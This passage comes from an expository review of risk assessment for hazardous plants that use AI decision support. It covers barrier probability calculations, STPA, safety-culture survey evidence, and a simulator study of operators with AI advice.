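The closest example is an aviation study that Nelson describes. Researchers reviewed 200 reports of aircraft with automated cockpits missing their assigned altitude, and kept those in which the automation contributed to the error. They placed each error on a diagram of the tasks and functions needed for flight. By far the largest group of errors occurred while pilots were setting up the autopilot to change altitude. Some pilots had also relied on the automation to monitor the altitude. Although the automation was conventional, the study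 shows why an analyst should reconsider the boxes for human tasks in a tree when adding a new tool.

Argonne's comparison of two drilling methods suggests how to do this. The newer method can detect an unwanted flow into the well after two or three barrels, compared with about ten for the older one, but it needs a rotating seal that can leak. Argonne drew a tree for each method and could see what the newer one improved and what new requirements it added. An assessor could do the same for a control room before and after it gets an AI tool.

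The following example is illustrative, and its probabilities do not come from a real plant. Suppose petrol is about to overflow at the terminal, and the AI tool has to warn the operator. The path has four requirements:

- The AI receives sound data (0.99).
- The situation is within the range covered by its training (0.95).
- It gives correct advice in time (0.98).
- The operator acts correctly in time (0.90).

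The path succeeds with probability 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.90 ≈ 0.83. It therefore fails in about 17 of every 100 developing overflows, even though no single requirement fails more than 10 per cent of the time.

With the high-level switch added as an independent automatic trip that works 99 per cent of the time, an overflow occurs only if both paths fail. The chance of success is then 1 − (0.17 × 0.01), or about 99.8 per cent. The table shows what happens when one of the original assumptions changes.

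| Change | AI and operator | With the automatic trip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 99.8% |
| The AI's advice is always correct and in time | 84.6% | 99.8% |
| The operator acts correctly 95% of the time | 87.6% | 99.9% |
| Only 60% of situations are within the training range | 52.4% | 99.5% |

Perfect advice adds less than two percentage points to the first path, because bad data, unfamiliar situations and operator errors remain. The last row may be the most realistic warning. A tool could be within its training range on 95 per cent of ordinary days but much less often during emergencies, and the calculation should use the figure for emergencies.

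Multiplying the four numbers is valid only if each is the chance of success when the earlier requirements have been met. The 0.90, for example, must come from operators who have received correct advice from this tool. The calculation also treats every situation outside the training range as a failure, although the AI might sometimes be right anyway, or the operator might notice the problem without it. The 83 per cent therefore covers only success by this path.

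The 99.8 per cent figure also holds only if the switch shares no causes of failure with the AI or the operator, and the inlet valve always closes. If the shared valve sticks once in every 200 emergencies, the chance of success falls to about 99.3 per cent, and overflows rise from 1.7 to 6.7 per 1,000 emergencies. With a perfect AI tool and a perfect operator, there would still be 5.

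## The view that safety depends on how people, AI and organisation interact

Success paths and barrier calculations start from the chance that a part fails, such as a gauge that sticks or an operator who reacts too late. Some assessors object that an accident can also happen when every part works as specified. In that case, checking each part separately will not reveal the problem.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is the best-known advocate of this view. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Sensors on the spacecraft's legs were meant to signal touchdown so that the software could shut down the descent engines at once. The sensors were also expected to give false signals when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements didn't mention this. The software treated a false signal as a landing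 and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

A safeguard can contribute to an accident even when it works as designed. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft on the runway but are dangerous in flight, so software blocks them until sensors detect that the aircraft has landed. In Moscow in 2012, a Tupolev touched down so softly in a crosswind that the weight switches on its wheels did not trigger. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy and applied high engine power to stop sooner. Because the software kept the reversers shut, the engines pushed the aircraft forward into an embankment.

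Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, applies the argument to process plants. Before the explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands, developers had deliberately given the control software features that made the reaction harder for operators to control. Leveson accepts that broken parts still cause accidents, but software doesn't wear out as a valve does. It usually causes harm by doing what its developers intended in a situation they had misunderstood.

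The fuel terminal could have such an accident even if every device passed its own test. Suppose the high-level switch trips four minutes before the tank would overflow at the normal delivery rate. The valve takes three minutes to close, and the flow hardly falls until the valve is almost shut. If the pipeline company doubles the flow, as its contract allows, the switch trips two minutes before the overflow, and petrol spills while the valve is still closing. The AI tool updates its forecast every ten minutes, as specified, so the operator may be relying on a forecast from before the change.

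### The four steps of STPA

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for anticipating such accidents. It treats safety as a control problem, so analysts look for ways people and machines could fail to keep the plant within safe limits.

The analysts begin with the **losses** they want to prevent, which can be anything the people concerned find unacceptable. For a chemical reactor, Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* lists economic loss and deaths from toxic exposure. The analysts then name the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. At the terminal, one hazard is petrol above the tank's safe level. A stuck gauge is only one possible cause of that hazard, and starting from it would make other causes easier to overlook.

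Next they draw the **control structure**, a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller receives. The operator controls the inlet valve and sees the gauge and the AI forecast. Managers give the operator instructions and receive reports, and the supplier updates the AI tool. Each controller acts on a picture of the current situation, which Leveson calls a process model, or a mental model if the controller is a person. Drawing the terminal's structure could reveal that nobody tells the operator or updates the AI tool when the pipeline company changes the flow.

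In the third step, the analysts look for **unsafe control actions**. An action can be unsafe in four ways, shown here for an operator who has to divert a delivery to a second tank.

| How the action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | The operator leaves the flow running into a nearly full tank |
| Someone takes it in the wrong situation | The operator diverts the flow when the second tank is already full |
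| The timing or order is wrong | The operator diverts the flow after the first tank has started to overflow |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The operator keeps filling the second tank until it overflows |

Analysts list these actions even when a safeguard should prevent the harm, because the safeguard may not suit the situation. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) suggests that errors in timing and duration may be especially hard to deal with when AI works much faster than the people controlling it.

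In the last step, analysts ask why a controller might take an unsafe action and why a safe command might have no effect. For human operators, the causes listed in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) are missing, late or unclear feedback, a mistaken mental model, and errors in procedures or other instructions.

### Applying STPA to an AI adviser

Suppose the terminal's AI tool forecasts forty more minutes of filling time when only fifteen remain, and the operator waits. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) counts a person's failure to override a tool's wrong recommendation as an unsafe control action of the "not provided" type. An accident report might end with that failure and blame the operator for trusting the software too much.

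An STPA analyst would then ask why waiting seemed reasonable. The screen may not show how old the forecast is, or the operator may think the tool has its own level sensor. The procedure may require operators to follow the forecast unless an alarm sounds. Each answer leads to a different requirement. The screen could show when the forecast was made and the flow rate it was based on, and the pipeline company could have to give notice before changing the flow. Both changes would give the operator information that more training in vigilance would not.

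The causes can also lie well outside the control room. MIT's research list summarises a 2025 analysis by Thomas, Kim and colleagues of health software at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, including tools that advise clinicians. The analysis found seven recurring weaknesses, including unused feedback and clinical rules that nobody was responsible for. Feedback could also go unused at a terminal if operators report bad forecasts to a manager who cannot get the supplier to correct the tool.

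More automation doesn't necessarily mean fewer unsafe actions to prevent. Thomas and France (2016) compared four designs for automated parking and found 50 per cent more unsafe control actions in the highly automated ones. Automation reduced the effect of some driver errors but introduced new ones. The count doesn't show which design would crash more often, since a single frequent error can cause more crashes than several rare ones.

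### How good is the evidence for STPA?

Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. The most useful test for process plants is a 2022 study by Jamal, Arif and colleagues, also in MIT's list. One team applied STPA to a real system, and another applied a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which specialists ask what would happen if flow, pressure or another condition departed from the design. Flaws in the system had already caused a costly incident, but neither team knew about them. Only the STPA team made recommendations that would have prevented the incident.

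Because the teams were blinded, this is better evidence than an analysis written after an accident. However, the study covered only one system, and the teams may have differed in skill. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also used STPA to find real flaws in control systems that teams using traditional methods had overlooked, and considered it a suitable complement to the regulator's existing work. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) reports on a trial in which experts from aviation authorities and NASA identified both benefits and limitations.

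John Thomas, who wrote the handbook with Leveson, is an author of all three studies, so more trials by people with no stake in the method would help. None of the three studies compares accident rates. STPA doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is. Analysts can rank scenarios by the losses they could cause, but managers at a terminal that can afford only five of forty improvements would also want to know which events are most likely.

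### When accepted knowledge is wrong

STPA analysts can only use what people know or can find out. In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, Downer (2010) calls an accident an "epistemic accident" if it happens because engineers held a belief that was logical and well founded but wrong.

Downer's example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. In 1988, an eighteen-foot strip of the Boeing 737's fuselage tore away at 24,000 feet, and a flight attendant died. Engineers had believed that cracks in the metal skin grew slowly enough for routine inspections to catch them. They had also divided the skin into ten-inch panels, with straps meant to stop a crack from spreading far. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches. Both protections failed because of corrosion and metal fatigue.

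Official investigators also blamed the airline's maintenance, so it is debatable whether anyone could have prevented the accident. Downer considers the failure of the crack-stopping design more important. Accidents caused by a mistaken engineering belief are more likely in highly innovative systems, and they tend to recur because other machines may depend on the same belief. They can also teach engineers something new, unlike Charles Perrow's "normal accidents", in which small, familiar faults combine in an unlucky way that will probably never be repeated.

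The idea matters for learning systems because a model can depend on an assumption that no engineer made. If every delivery in the terminal tool's training data had a steady flow, its forecasts may be accurate only when the flow is steady, even though nobody recorded that condition. If a supplier sells the same model to forty terminals, all of them have the same weakness. Retraining can remove the assumption or introduce another, so years of good experience with one version are weaker evidence about the next.

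More testing helps only up to a point. The MIT Press Reader's *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* argues that even exhaustive tests and models can't capture every detail of how a jetliner behaves over billions of hours. A terminal has far less operating experience to learn from than aviation does.

Leveson's *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026) calls Perrow's theory unnecessarily pessimistic about what engineers can do. Leveson proposes recording the assumptions on which a design's safety depends and watching for signs that they no longer hold. If the terminal had recorded its maximum delivery rate as an assumption, the pipeline company's change would have prompted a review of the switch. The Aloha engineers could also have recorded their belief about slow cracks, but they would still have needed a way to discover that it was wrong, and unrecognised assumptions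 are the hardest to monitor.

### The NTNU alignment factor

Researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) want to bring these interactions into the risk calculation itself. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, start from the usual expression, which describes risk as a list of possible accidents. Each entry has a scenario (*s*), its likelihood (*f*) and its consequences (*c*). They put a "socio-technical alignment" factor, STA, in front of the list:

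Risk = STA × {scenario, likelihood, consequence}

The factor is greater than 0 and at most 2. A value of 1 leaves the risk unchanged, a lower value reduces it and a higher value increases it. The factor has a technical part, which covers matters such as how clearly the AI system or its developers explain the system's task and limits. The human part covers operators' competence, knowledge and trust, and the organisational part covers safety culture and training. All three parts must be well aligned for the factor to fall below 1.

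Their example is a system for refuelling ships with liquid hydrogen. An AI model predicts, 200 seconds ahead, whether leaking hydrogen will reach a flammable concentration. The warning lets operators activate safety barriers before that happens. If the gas does reach that concentration, an automatic emergency shutdown should stop the refuelling. A missed warning can therefore lead to an accident only if the shutdown also fails or is insufficient.

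Flehmig and colleagues compared two designs. The simpler one's only special safeguard for the AI was a voting mechanism. The other added a component that monitors the AI and one that checks its input data. They argue that these additions don't necessarily reduce risk, although a conventional analysis would typically conclude that they do because the AI would miss fewer dangerous leaks. Operators may not understand the monitor's messages, the task becomes more complex, and staff need procedures for cases where the AI, the monitor and their own judgement disagree.

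Suppose the barriers need 90 of the 200 seconds to take effect, which leaves the operator 110 seconds to decide. If the operator spends 60 of those working out why the monitor disagrees with the AI, only 50 remain. The 90 and 60 seconds are invented, and the study contains no measurements of either. It also gives no value of the factor for either design. The example shows how extra safeguards could increase risk, but not that these two would.

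### Problems with the factor

The proposal doesn't specify the function that combines the three parts. Suppose an assessor scores them on the same scale as the factor and gives 0.6 for the technical part, 0.7 for the human part and 1.7 for the organisation. The result then depends on the formula, since the mean of these scores is 1.0 and their product is about 0.71.

| Way of combining the scores | Factor | Effect on estimated risk |
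|---|---|---|
| Multiply them | 0.71 | Falls by 29% |
| Take the average | 1.0 | None |
| Take the worst score | 1.7 | Rises by 70% |

The requirement that all three parts be aligned rules out multiplying their scores, which fails for some sets of scores, and averaging them, which fails for others. Taking the worst score meets the requirement, but so would many other formulas.

The factor is also uncalibrated, as nobody has shown that sites with a factor of 1.5 have 50 per cent more risk than sites with a factor of 1. The limit of 2 has no evident reason either, and in the earlier example of two checks at the terminal, causes shared by the AI and the operator raised joint misses more than fivefold in the worst case. A single factor also applies equally to every scenario, so poor training in the use of the AI would raise the estimated risk from a ruptured hose as much as the risk from an ignored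 warning.

Applying the factor may also count human error twice. Suppose operators fail to act on 10 per cent of warnings, and poor training raises this to 20 per cent. An analyst who uses the new figure doubles the calculated risk from ignored warnings. Multiplying by an alignment factor of 1.5 because of the same poor training would bring it to three times the original. In the hydrogen case, Flehmig and colleagues describe the factor as working through the probabilities of events. They also concede that the usual expression can already include these influences indirectly, though analysts may then neglect them.

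The proposal is more useful for questioning a design than as a formula. In a conventional calculation, an analyst can count the benefit of a new monitor while keeping the old estimate of operator error. The factor gives the analyst a reason to check whether that estimate still holds. A team could test this by having operators respond to the same simulated leaks with and without the monitor. It could then use the measured error rates in the conventional calculation, which would make the factor unnecessary. Flehmig and colleagues say their case is not a formal validation and that the next task is to develop and validate measures for the three parts.

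### The barrier school's reply

Assessors who rely on barriers can fairly answer that their models already include people and organisations, both as barrier elements and as influences on how well barriers work, and that Equinor's model covers AI that affects human tasks. Their approach can also account for the terminal's fast delivery. If the barrier must stop the flow before an overflow at the highest permitted delivery rate, a switch that trips two minutes before the overflow is inadequate, even if it works perfectly.

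Leveson objects to the diagrams themselves, and has called bow-ties the "least powerful and least useful" modelling language available. A presentation published by SINTEF groups them with the domino and Swiss cheese models, as pictures that show the same simple chain of events and leave out wider problems in the organisation. *Building Nonlinear, Systemic Bow Ties, Using Functional Barriers* (2024) defends bow-ties as a clear way to prompt discussion and proposes extending them to cover more complex interactions.

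The two schools are closer than this dispute suggests, since Leveson and Thomas count barriers as one form of control. A bow-tie can include the operator, the AI tool and the pipeline company's right to double the flow. But the people drawing it have to know about that right, and they are more likely to find out if someone from the pipeline company helps draw it.

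## Whether culture and audit scores predict accidents

A regulator that oversees two hundred sites can obtain a questionnaire average or an audit score for each, even though it can't study how people, software and management interact at every site. If low scores tend to come before accidents, the regulator can use them to decide which sites to inspect first.

Many assessors regard the link between these scores and accidents as established. Miller, Hammond and colleagues (2019) cite empirical evidence that safety performance improves as safety culture does. Critics respond that the scores measure only the opinions people give in questionnaires and the paperwork auditors check. Both sides can cite figures, but most are for workplace injuries, because major accidents are too rare to study statistically.

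### Too few accidents to compare

If a plant has a major accident on average once in every 1,000 years of operation, a hundred such plants would have about one every ten years. An accident at a plant with a low score would prove little, since it had to happen at one of the plants.

If the lower-scoring half of the plants were twice as dangerous as the rest, they would have two-thirds of the accidents. A researcher would need about 70 accidents to have an 80 per cent chance of telling this apart from an even split, by the usual statistical standard. The hundred plants would take 700 years to have that many.

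Researchers therefore count more common events, mostly injuries. Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues (2026) warn that minor injuries dominate these counts and make it harder to learn about serious ones. Near misses are more numerous, but the count depends on whether people report them. Equipment failures, such as a valve that sticks in a test, are closer to what causes an explosion, but most studies don't use them.

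To test whether survey scores predict injuries, a researcher has to count injuries that happen after the survey. If staff answer a survey in June and the researcher compares their answers with the previous year's injuries, any link may exist only because the injuries lowered people's opinion of the company.

The source of the outcome data also matters. *Sustainable safety practices and hazard management in the oil and gas industry* (Jamil, Nordin and colleagues, 2025) took both its culture scores and its safety outcomes from one survey of 350 Malaysian employees. Employees who think well of their company may rate both highly, whatever the condition of its equipment.

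### How well surveys predict injuries

Researchers express the link between scores and injuries as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Zero means no link, and a negative correlation means that better scores go with fewer injuries. Meta-analyses pool the correlations from many studies.

*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) separated studies that counted injuries after the survey from those that counted them before it. It also distinguished a group's average score from one person's view. *Safety climate and safety outcomes* (Jiang, Lavaysse and Probst, 2019) pooled a larger set of studies (81,213 people in 120 samples) but used only individual views.

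| Meta-analysis | What it compared | Samples | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beus and colleagues | Group's score and later injuries | 11 | −0.24 |
| Beus and colleagues | Earlier injuries and group's score | 10 | −0.29 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Individual's view and accidents or injuries, before or after | 47 | −0.14 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Individual's view and safe behaviour | 86 | 0.49 |

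A correlation of −0.24 provides some information, but not much. Suppose a company ranks its sites by score and inspects the half with the worse scores. If scores and injury rates both follow a bell curve, about 58 per cent of the inspected sites will be among the half with higher injury rates, compared with 50 per cent if the company picked sites at random.

The correlation also varies widely around the average. Beus and colleagues estimated that the true correlation with later injuries could be anywhere from −0.65 to 0.18, depending on the setting. For the more serious injuries that US employers must record, the correlation was only −0.08, though this figure came from two small samples.

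How strongly survey scores correlate with injuries depends on what the survey asks. Staff views of management's commitment to safety had a correlation of −0.30 with later injuries, and were the only part of the surveys that predicted them consistently across settings. Questions about how risky the job is had a stronger correlation with past injuries, at −0.47, but they inflate the result because a roofer who calls the work dangerous may be describing the hazards of roofing rather than how the employer manages safety.

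Other pooled results are more favorable to surveys. Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, found a correlation of −0.39 between group scores and injuries across six studies, but did not separate injuries before the survey from those after it. Clarke's 2006 meta-analysis did separate them and found a stronger correlation with later accidents (−0.35) than with earlier ones (−0.22), but the stronger figure came from only six studies. In the larger set, Jiang and colleagues found the opposite, with a correlation about 0.13 closer to zero when the injuries came after the survey, a gap almost as large as the average correlation.

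Predictions also seem to become less accurate over time. Beus and colleagues found weaker links in studies that followed injuries for longer. A four-year study of 42 chemical manufacturing sites in a dozen countries found that surveys predicted incidents best within a month. Its lead researcher, Mindy Bergman, said in Safety+Health's *Safety assessments should be conducted at least every 3 months, study says* that the surveys had "basically no predictive power" from four months on. If that holds generally, an annual staff survey is of little use for predicting incidents for most of the year.

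### The study of 63 nuclear sites

*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) is the most relevant study for hazardous operations. It uses a survey answered by 2,876 people at 63 nuclear sites, 97 per cent of all US sites, in the summer of 2010. It compares each site's average survey score with regulator and industry records for 2010 and 2011, so the outcomes were not self-reported.

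The table gives the correlations for the overall culture score. An asterisk marks those that chance alone would produce less than one time in twenty.

| Recorded outcome | Same year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Inspection findings linked to wider weaknesses | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Concerns that staff took to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
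| Events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Injuries that led to lost or restricted work | 0.01 | −0.25 |

The full study made 22 such comparisons, some of them overlapping, and 13 were statistically significant, where chance would produce about one. The survey's relation to how often reactors shut down unexpectedly suggests that it measures more than opinion. The links a year later also fit poorly with the four-month limit at the chemical sites. Perhaps lasting differences between plants are easier to predict than the timing of incidents at any one plant.

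The individual figures are much less certain than the overall pattern. With 63 sites, a correlation of −0.27 is compatible with a true value between about −0.02 and −0.49. Together, the nine parts of the survey accounted for 20 per cent of the variation in the next year's shutdowns, or 6 per cent after adjustment for the number of parts.

A more basic problem is that the comparison did not account for how each site had performed before the survey. A plant with ageing pumps might have had shutdowns in 2009, discouraged staff in 2010 and more shutdowns in 2011. Its managers could then have foreseen the 2011 shutdowns from the maintenance log, without the survey. Morrow and colleagues say their findings are exploratory and can't show cause and effect.

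Two parts of the survey, questioning attitude and decision making, were linked to the widest range of outcomes. Personal responsibility did worst. Staff rated it 6.54 out of 7 on average, probably because few people will deny that raising safety concerns is their job.

Evidence from offshore work is more limited. The National Academies cite research that links staff attitudes to fewer hydrocarbon leaks, which are about the closest outcome to a major accident that such studies measure. Morrow and colleagues describe an earlier study of 13 offshore installations in which those with better scores had fewer accidents, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

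### Management systems and audit scores

There is less evidence on whether safety management systems prevent accidents. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Safety Management Systems* noted that these systems were required in aviation, shipping and railways, although advocates had presented little empirical evidence of how they affect safety. The bureau commissioned a systematic review, which Darby's *SMS Under the Microscope* (2013) covered in asking whether the concept had been "oversold".

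Once a regulator requires every airline to have a safety management system, researchers can't compare airlines that have one with airlines that don't. Before it is required, the companies that adopt one voluntarily may already be more careful than the others. Accident rates in aviation, nuclear power and rail may have fallen since the systems were introduced, but equipment and training also improved over the same decades. These problems don't show that the systems are useless, but they do mean that a company can't cite having one as evidence of a lower accident rate.

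An audit score is also weaker evidence than an audit finding. Suppose an auditor checks 100 items at each of two fuel terminals. One loses a point for an overdue test of the inlet valve, and the other loses a point for an unsigned visitor log. Both score 99, but only the first may be unable to stop an overflow. Giving the valve test more weight would help, but someone would have to decide how much.

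Turning a questionnaire score into a grade also involves judgement, because grading scales differ. *Assessing safety culture* (Wright, Canham and Watson, 2017) reproduces three of them. A score of 83 per cent of the maximum earns the top grade, "generative", on one scale but only "average" on the other two, so a company that can choose its scale has some control over its grade.

### What happens when a company changes its culture

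Experiments are a better test than surveys alone, because researchers try to change the culture and then observe what follows. The FAA's 2026 review by Beckel and colleagues describes an experiment in which supervisors received feedback for eight weeks on how many of their conversations with workers were about safety. The share about safety rose from 9 to 58 per cent, and earplug use rose from 25 to 73 per cent. In this case, as assessors would expect, safety climate scores improved and injuries fell, while injuries rose in a comparison group.

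In other cases, the measures diverged or worsened after training. After a short leadership course at construction companies, supervisors said they understood safety leadership better, but the researchers measured no change among their workers. At Swedish building sites, climate scores fell after training in how to run planning meetings, while scores at the comparison sites rose. Workers may have seen the meetings as a drive for efficiency, and two of the three sites had recently had layoffs and changes of management.

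Amtrak tried a programme similar to one that had preceded a steep fall in derailments on another railway, but Amtrak's failed. Its steering committee excluded supervisors and managers, so employees weren't sure who was in charge or whom to tell about a problem. The programme also had no measurable goals. An assessor who sees that a company has a culture programme therefore knows very little until someone checks how it runs.

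Beckel and colleagues caution that many of the studies lacked a control group or objective outcomes, and that journals are more likely to publish successes. The review also found no interventions for the two traits that had the most links with plant performance in the nuclear results, so a site that scores badly on those traits has good reason for concern but no proven way to improve them.

### Good injury figures before two disasters

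The official investigation of the Texas City explosion, which Wright and colleagues quote, found that the refinery's very low injury rate had misled BP about process safety, the control of hazards such as fires and explosions.

On the day of the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, managers from BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, were on board, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time injury. According to the National Academies, independent investigations of the disaster found that the safety culture was deficient.

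Wright and colleagues have seen organisations strictly enforce personal safety rules for maintenance staff while tolerating shortcuts in the maintenance itself to keep to schedule. Staff at such a site who fill in a questionnaire about "safety" in general may think only of personal safety and give high scores. Wright and colleagues therefore advise assessors to define the kind of safety they mean and, where attitudes differ between kinds, to assess each separately.

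These disasters are good evidence that a low injury rate doesn't rule out serious danger. They are weaker evidence that a poor safety culture predicts disaster, because refineries that haven't had an explosion don't get comparable investigations. We would need to know how many of those refineries had the same culture to estimate how much it raises the risk.

### When the score becomes a target

A score is most informative to an assessor when the easiest way to improve it is to improve the site. Rewards can encourage people to improve the score without improving the site. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly for fear of discipline and of losing incentives.

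Suppose the terminal has 30 injuries a year and staff report 20 of them. The company then ties everyone's bonus to the number of reported injuries, and staff report only 10. The official rate has halved and everyone gets the bonus, but the site is as dangerous as before and the company has lost ten reports it could have learned from.

Targets can even penalise better teams. Beckel and colleagues describe a study of hospital nurses in which teams that felt safer speaking up were more likely to report treatment errors. A manager with a target for fewer error reports would have ranked those teams below ones that kept quiet.

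Culture surveys are open to the same pressure. A manager whose bonus depends on the result can hold the survey just after a popular pay rise, or hint that a low score will bring in consultants. Audit scores may become easier to raise as companies adopt AI that drafts documents, since software could fill the gaps in a terminal's records in an afternoon without anyone working on the equipment. Precautions include keeping scores out of pay decisions and comparing them with something a manager can't easily influence, such as an unannounced test of the high-level switch.

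### Scores at sites that use AI

None of the predictive studies described here tested scores at sites that use AI. The nuclear survey dates from 2010, and Jiang and colleagues ended their main literature search in April 2016. The link between scores and accidents could be weaker where AI gives advice. Operators may rightly trust their managers and still follow a forecasting tool that has become less accurate, a problem a standard questionnaire wouldn't cover. The link could also be stronger, because staff who feel free to speak up may report bad forecasts before they cause harm.

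Researchers could test whether survey scores predict accidents by surveying staff before their sites introduce AI and then counting barrier failures. Ideally, a random half of the sites would adopt the AI tool immediately and the rest would adopt it later. The outcome could be the share of shutdown valves and level switches that fail their tests, recorded by people who don't know the survey scores. Petrol can't overflow from a tank unless the barriers against it fail, so these failures are more closely linked to major accidents than minor injuries are. Test records are also more usable than reports of AI incidents, because very few such reports exist.

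Each half of the study would need about 120 sites to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of −0.25. The US nuclear industry had only about 65 sites at the time of the 2010 survey, so the study would probably have to include chemical plants or offshore installations in several countries. Showing that AI had changed the correlation would require even more sites.

The researchers would have to keep test intervals the same at every site. Otherwise, an AI tool that recommends fewer valve tests would reduce the number of recorded failures even if the valves failed just as often. They would also need to control for each site's failures before the survey. If the scores did not predict failures better than that record alone, a regulator would do better to read the maintenance logs. If the scores predicted failures at the sites that waited to adopt AI but not at those using it, assessors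 would have to rewrite the questionnaire.

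## Whether AI decision support makes control-room operators safer

Major accidents are too rare to show whether AI advice helps operators, but researchers can create repeated faults in a simulator and compare operators with and without the advice. Supporters expect the advice to help operators find the right action sooner, especially when dozens of alarms sound at once. Sceptics expect operators to stop monitoring the process themselves and not know what to do when the advice is wrong. The same system could have both effects, so an experiment's results depend heavily on what it measures and whether it includes wrong advice.

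Some control rooms already use AI decision support, although it is not yet clear whether it makes operators safer. Viebahn, Niforatos and Koster report in *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support* that AI advice is in use at electricity grid companies such as TenneT, which has a tool called GridOptions.

### What the experiments measure

The most direct measures are time and correctness. Reaction time usually runs from the start of the fault to the operator's first relevant action, and response time runs until the operator makes the correct setting. Researchers also record whether the plant stayed within its limits. This matters most for safety, because an operator can react quickly but reach for the wrong valve, and responding two minutes sooner prevents nothing if there were twenty minutes to spare.

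The usual measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. They rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, and the overall score is the average of the six ratings.

Situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next, is harder to measure. With the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people rate their own awareness afterwards. Someone who never noticed a falling pressure may give a high rating because they missed it. The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) avoids this problem because researchers ask operators questions while they work, such as where the pressure is heading. The questions can interrupt the task or remind the operator to look at a gauge, but they are practical to use with working operators. PNNL,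 a US government laboratory, used questions of this kind in simulator training for four utilities.

Eye trackers and smartwatches collect data without the operator having to answer questions. Pupils tend to widen with mental effort, and the pulse tends to rise with stress. But pupils also react to light, and a calm operator may have the plant under control or may have stopped thinking about it.

### The formaldehyde plant

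Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, used most of these measures on a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. It has 80 alarms, some of them irrelevant nuisance alarms. Participants had to deal with three faults:

- The automatic pressure control on the methanol tank fails, and the operator has to set the flow of nitrogen into the tank by hand.
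- The tank's main nitrogen supply fails. The backup starts slowly, so the operator also has to slow a pump to keep the pressure from dropping too fast.
- Cooling fails in another part of the plant. Only a colleague on site can repair it, and until then the operator has to keep the reactor from overheating.

The AI has two parts. The first is a probabilistic model that links readings, faults, actions and consequences. It detects a fault by looking for readings that do not belong together, such as automatic mode being on while the nitrogen flow is low:

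conflict = log [P(automatic mode) × P(low flow) ÷ P(automatic mode and low flow)]

Suppose automatic mode is on 90 per cent of the time, the flow is low 5 per cent of the time, and the two coincide only 0.1 per cent of the time. The ratio is then 0.9 × 0.05 ÷ 0.001 = 45, and its logarithm is positive, which indicates a conflict. The model next checks whether a fault would explain the readings. For the second fault, it first diagnoses a failed control valve. Ten seconds later the flow is still low, and the model changes the diagnosis to a failed nitrogen supply.

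The model then forecasts the next ten minutes in one-minute steps and compares possible actions by their expected cost. If a tank explosion costs $1 million, an action that leaves a 2 per cent chance of explosion has an expected cost of $20,000, and one that leaves a 0.1 per cent chance has an expected cost of $1,000. For the first fault, the best action is to set the nitrogen flow by hand to between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour.

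Operators need a single number rather than a range, so the second part, a reinforcement learning agent, picks one, in this case 5.6. The system shows that number only if it falls within the model's range, and otherwise shows the model's own advice. This stops the agent from recommending extreme values, but it doesn't help if the model has diagnosed the wrong fault and its range is wrong.

The 48 volunteers were mostly students, many of them taking a master's in chemical engineering. Twenty-three worked with on-screen procedures alone, and 25 also had the AI's advice. The table gives average reaction times for the 21 people in each group whose performance the researchers analysed.

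| Fault | Without AI | With AI | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control | 276 seconds | 107 seconds | Yes |
| Nitrogen supply | 267 seconds | 63 seconds | Yes |
| Reactor cooling | 190 seconds | 117 seconds | No |

These are large gains for the first two faults. The AI group also completed its response to the second fault much faster, in 155 seconds compared with 361.

The AI group, however, showed less situation awareness, scoring significantly lower on the SPAM questions overall and on those about monitoring and intervention, though not on those about planning. The SART ratings showed no significant difference, so the people with AI did not feel less aware. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suspect over-reliance, because working through a procedure takes longer but teaches the operator what is going on. They suggest using the AI only when time is short.

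They also report that the AI reduced workload, but their figures hardly support this. The overall NASA-TLX score did not differ significantly, and of its six parts only frustration fell, which is welcome in a control room but isn't the same as less work. If the six parts were independent, the chance of at least one significant difference by luck would be about one in four (1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26).

The biggest limitation is that the researchers tested the AI on faults they had built it to handle. For the cooling fault, they considered a model of the whole process infeasible, so they built a smaller one for that scenario. The experiment therefore shows what good advice can do in situations the software's designers foresaw. Two of the seven authors also worked for Hugin Expert, the company whose software the team used to build the model.

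### Pupils, pulse and alarms

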